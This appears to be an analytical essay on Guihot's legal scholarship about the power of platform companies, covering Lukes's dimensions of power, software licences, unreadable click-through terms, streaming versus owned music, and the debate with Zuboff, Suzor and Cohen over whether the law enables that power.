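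Guihot uses the term "platform entities" for large technology companies whose services and infrastructure users depend on, such as Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft. They operate under informational capitalism, an economy in which wealth comes chiefly from controlling data and the systems that process it. In Karl Marx's time, a factory owner had power over workers because he owned the building and machines. Guihot thinks the modern equivalents of that property are harder to see because they are spread across phones, operating systems, apps and distant servers.

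Other writers had concentrated on the data that companies collect. The best known is Shoshana Zuboff, an American scholar who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. Guihot adds that data are only part of what the companies own. He does not analyse AI separately, but he lists the AI that keeps users engaged and tracks their preferences among the companies' means of production, and he notes that companies often claim their algorithms as trade secrets.

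In 2017 he had treated company power mainly as a problem for governments. In the later article he asks how the companies got that power. To answer, he studies the everyday relationship between a company and its users rather than relying on competition law, which he had practised and taught. He thinks competition regulators have too little money and too few lawyers to match the companies, and that by the time a market has failed, it is probably too late to change the behaviour that made a company powerful.

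### Three dimensions of power

Guihot takes his theory of power from the political theorist Steven Lukes, whose book *Power: A Radical View* came out in 1974. For Lukes, one party has power over another when it affects the other significantly and against the other's interests. He thought this could happen in three ways, or "dimensions".

In the first dimension, the conflict is open and anyone can see who is using power. Guihot gives two examples from 2021, when Australia planned to make Google and Facebook pay for news. Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, and Facebook briefly stopped Australians from sharing news.

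In the second dimension, a powerful party keeps a dispute from coming into the open. Guihot's examples are companies that claim trade secrecy over their algorithms, send disputes to private arbitration, or rely on section 230 of the American Communications Decency Act, which protects internet services from liability for what other people post. A user who suspects an algorithm treated her unfairly may be unable to see how it works or take her complaint to a public court.

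The third dimension of power works by shaping what people want or accept, without open conflict. People may accept an arrangement because they can imagine no alternative, see it as natural, or believe it is good for them. The political scientist John Gaventa used this idea in a 1980 study of Appalachian miners who faced powerful mining companies and unions. He looked for signs such as social myths and learned helplessness, in which people stop trying to change things because trying has never worked. Guihot finds similar signs in people who click "I Agree" on terms they have not read.

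### What users own and what they borrow

Someone who buys a laptop owns the metal and silicon, but usually has only a licence to use the operating system. The company can change the licence's terms or withdraw it, and without the software the laptop is useless. Companies can also change a product after selling it. Amazon's Ring doorbells contained a dormant feature for sharing a wireless network among neighbours, and in 2021 Amazon switched it on. Owners could opt out, but Guihot points out that they first had to find the right setting.

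Lawyers often describe property as a "bundle of rights", including the rights to use a thing, keep others from using it, and sell it or give it away. In *Yanner v Eaton* (1999), the High Court of Australia said that property is a legal relationship with a thing and refers to a degree of power over it. On this view, the laptop's buyer holds some of the rights and the software company holds others, including rights over the software the laptop needs to work.

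Contract law makes the arrangement binding. Each of the billions of users accepts the terms separately, usually with one click and no chance to negotiate, and property law then protects whatever the company has kept for itself. The companies needed no special statute. Guihot adds that the law permits whatever it does not prohibit, and that the companies hired very good lawyers to use that freedom.

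He extends the argument to users' own work. Microsoft's terms disclaim ownership of what users create but give the company a worldwide, royalty-free licence to copy, keep and display it for purposes that include improving its products. Amazon's cloud terms let customers retrieve their files only if they have paid their bills. Guihot compares Amazon to a warehouse that keeps goods until the owner pays for storage.

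This part of the argument is less convincing. Guihot calls the licence that users receive to run software a "mere license", the least of the property rights, but he says the licence that Microsoft and Google receive to use people's documents gives them property rights in those documents. The companies, unlike the users, do physically control the servers. But a novelist who stores her manuscript with Microsoft still owns the copyright and can sell the book to a publisher, so she has given up much less than the word "property" suggests.

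Repetition makes the arrangement seem normal. Guihot thinks this starts in schools that give children iPads, where they learn to click "I Agree" before they can understand the terms. Adults then get used to constant updates and new conditions. If everyone agrees to the terms, doing so comes to look acceptable. Guihot cites research by Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe, who found that people judge whether something is normal partly by how common it is and partly by whether they think it is right.

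His best evidence about the terms themselves is a 2019 study by Uri Benoliel and Shmuel Becher, who applied readability tests to 500 online agreements that users accept with a click. The recommended score was at least 60, and 498 of the agreements scored lower. Guihot concludes that companies ask users to agree to unreadable contracts and expect the contracts to go unread. The study supports the claim that the contracts are unreadable, but it tested only their wording, so it can't show what the companies expected or whether users would have refused clearer terms.

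### From records to streaming

Guihot's fullest example is music. Someone who bought a record did not own the copyright in the songs, but she owned the disc and could play it whenever she liked, take it to a friend's house or sell it. In the early 2000s, Apple's iPod and iTunes store replaced the disc with a file. According to Guihot, Apple then amended its licence so that a customer could play the songs on only five devices, which meant that the customer's interest in the music lasted only as long as five computers did. Listeners have since moved to Spotify and similar services, where they never own a copy.

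A listener who pays A$13 a month for streaming spends A$1,560 over ten years. The same money would buy 60 albums at A$26 each (both prices are invented). With the albums, she could stop spending and go on listening, or sell the collection. As a subscriber, she can hear millions of songs, but she has nothing to sell, and the service can raise its price or drop her favourite album.

Guihot overstates what happened with iTunes. Apple limited how many computers a customer could authorise at one time, but she could remove an old one to add a new one. Apple dropped copy protection from its songs in 2009, and customers kept their purchases when it replaced the iTunes program on Macs in 2019. He is therefore wrong to say that the music people thought they owned "is no longer available to us". His broader point about streaming is stronger, because listeners who once owned their music now mostly rent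 it, and hardly anyone objected.

### Lawless companies, or companies with good lawyers?

Guihot insists that the companies did all this within the law. That puts him at odds with Zuboff and with Nicolas Suzor, one of his co-authors on *Nudging Robots*.

Zuboff argued that Google succeeded partly by claiming territory "not yet subject to law". Her argument is strongest about timing. A company that starts collecting a new kind of data before any legislature has thought about it can be rich enough to fight the rules by the time someone proposes them.

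Suzor made a different argument in his book *Lawless* (2019). He wrote that the law provides almost no oversight of these companies' decisions, because their terms of service give them complete discretion over what to remove, and section 230 protects them from liability for much of what they leave up. Suppose a photographer in Brisbane gets most of her customers through a social media account, and the company closes it without giving a reason. The contract allows this, and she gets no hearing or independent appeal, though she would expect both if a government agency cancelled her business licence.

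Guihot replies that this is contract law working as intended. Parties set their own terms and courts enforce them, so if the photographer sued, a court would probably find for the company. Section 230 is also a law, which Congress chose to pass. People may dislike the results, but he thinks they should complain that the law favours the wrong side. He draws on the American legal scholar Julie Cohen (not the Cohen who wrote about nudges), who argues that companies could take users' data because existing legal privileges treated it as raw material, free for anyone to collect.

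In *The Law of Informational Capitalism*, Kapczynski (2020) compared Zuboff's and Cohen's books and also preferred Cohen's. She thought Zuboff underestimated law's role in creating and maintaining private power.

Guihot's description of how the companies work is better, because their licences and arbitration clauses would have little effect if courts refused to enforce them. But Suzor's complaint still stands, because a court that enforces the photographer's contract as written does not consider whether the company treated her fairly. Suzor can reasonably say that nobody oversees the company's decision.

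The two diagnoses lead to different reforms. If the problem is a lack of oversight, a parliament should add some, for example by making companies give reasons and hear appeals. If the companies' power comes from rules that courts already enforce, a parliament should change those rules, because otherwise the companies will keep the same rights whatever procedures it adds. The photographer might learn why she lost her account under the first reform, but she might get it back under the second if a court could refuse to enforce the term that let the company close it.

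Australia already has a law of the second kind. Under the Australian Consumer Law, a court can strike out an unfair term in a standard-form consumer contract, and since November 2023 it can also fine the business. One of the statute's examples of a term that may be unfair is a term that lets only one party change the contract, and Guihot says the platforms' terms do this. So the law he describes as a tool of the powerful can also limit them somewhat, though a user still needs a regulator or a lawyer to bring the case.

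Guihot rejects talk of lawlessness because he thinks particular legal choices produced the companies' power. Kapczynski is hopeful about reform for the same reason, since voters can make different choices. But she warns that other areas of law, including trade law and the constitutional protection of property and commercial speech, now shield private power from democratic change. These obstacles could hinder either kind of reform in the United States.

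Guihot does not choose between reforms. In his conclusion, he warns that wealth will keep moving from citizens to technology companies, and says that exposing how the companies claim power will help people resist it. In the article's first footnote, he expects regulators to be able to target more specific conduct once people understand these relationships better. The ending is modest for such a sweeping argument, since he does not identify which terms legislators should ban.

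### Proving a power that nobody sees

Third-dimension power is hard to prove because it produces no open conflict. A company may also exercise it without meaning to. Guihot accepts Lukes's answer that inaction can cause harm, and compares it to negligence law, where a doctor who fails to warn a patient of a danger may be liable for what follows. Although a company is made up of many people, he places responsibility on the directors and managers who had the power to decide and could foresee the consequences. He also mentions that it may be difficult to find a single cause, but offers no solution.

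The difficulty is serious because users may help create their own dependence. *How Digital Platforms Organize Immaturity* (2023), an article in *Business Ethics Quarterly*, treats people's loss of independent judgment as self-inflicted and says it emerges without anyone orchestrating it. Guihot, by contrast, says the companies "encouraged or even engineered" users' acceptance. If people mostly joined a service because their friends had, the directors are harder to blame for the result, although they certainly profited from it.

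Users may also accept the terms because they like the service. The subscriber with millions of songs may know that she owns none of them and think A$13 a month is a good price. On Lukes's theory, her contentment doesn't rule out power, because people under third-dimension power can believe that it benefits them. But then both complaints and silence seem to count as evidence of power, and it is hard to imagine what would count as evidence against it.

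A researcher could test the claim by showing 1,000 new users the usual terms and another 1,000 a one-page summary, then offering both groups a similar service with better terms for A$2 a month more. If 50 people in the first group and 400 in the second paid the extra, that would show that the unreadable terms had kept users from noticing something they cared about. If about 50 in each group paid, it would seem much more likely that users had chosen to accept the usual terms. A follower of Lukes could still say that the companies had shaped everyone's preferences years earlier, but would need other evidence. Guihot reports no such experiment.

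Guihot quotes users who told the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, the national competition regulator, that they felt they had no choice. One said that people had to use Facebook "even grudgingly" to keep in touch, because their friends and family were there. Guihot takes this as a sign of helplessness. It also has a simpler explanation, which is that a social network becomes more useful as more people join. A grudging user already knows the problem, so she would gain more from a rule that let her message Facebook users from another service than from a clearer contract.

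The theory also requires that the power work against users' interests. Guihot's main answer is inequality, for which he relies on the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued that accumulated wealth grows faster than output or wages when the return on capital is higher than economic growth. If capital earned 5% a year and its owners reinvested all the earnings, A$100 would become about A$163 in ten years, while an economy of A$100 growing at 2% a year would reach about A$122. But the argument applies to all wealth, including houses and farms, and Guihot does not estimate how much inequality comes from software licences or terms of service.

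His broad use of "platform entities" causes a further problem. *Introduction to the special issue on Locating and theorising platform power*, in *Internet Policy Review*, criticises the tendency to treat platform power as uniform and recommends studying how people come to depend on particular platforms. That dependence varies even among Guihot's own examples. Netflix and hundreds of thousands of other businesses rent computing from Amazon, but Netflix has lawyers and can negotiate, unlike a child with a school iPad. Guihot admits in his first footnote that he does not separate the platform, the company and its directors.

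### The consumer law article and later work

Guihot had already applied Lukes's theory to technology companies in "Platform Power, Technology, and Law: Consumer Powerlessness in Information Capitalism", a 2021 article with Hannah McNaught in *Law, Innovation and Technology*. He cites it twice in the 2022 article, once for a longer account of Lukes and once on how consumer law applies to platforms. He does not repeat its conclusions, which may be why he says little about unfair terms.

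Guihot signed the 2022 article as a senior lecturer, which suggests that he became an associate professor in late 2022 or later. He thanked Professors Dan Hunter and John Flood for their help with early drafts. He also promised further research on power relations, but no scholarly article by him after October 2022 is easy to find. QUT's list of his selected publications stops at 2019 and omits both articles on platforms, so it does not settle whether one exists.

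He has spoken publicly about AI since his promotion. Aaron Snoswell of QUT's Generative AI Lab interviewed him about how AI is already affecting legal practice and policy in *The New Reality of AI and the Law*, an undated episode of the podcast The Random Sample. An Australian Research Council centre produces the podcast for people who work in data and mathematics.
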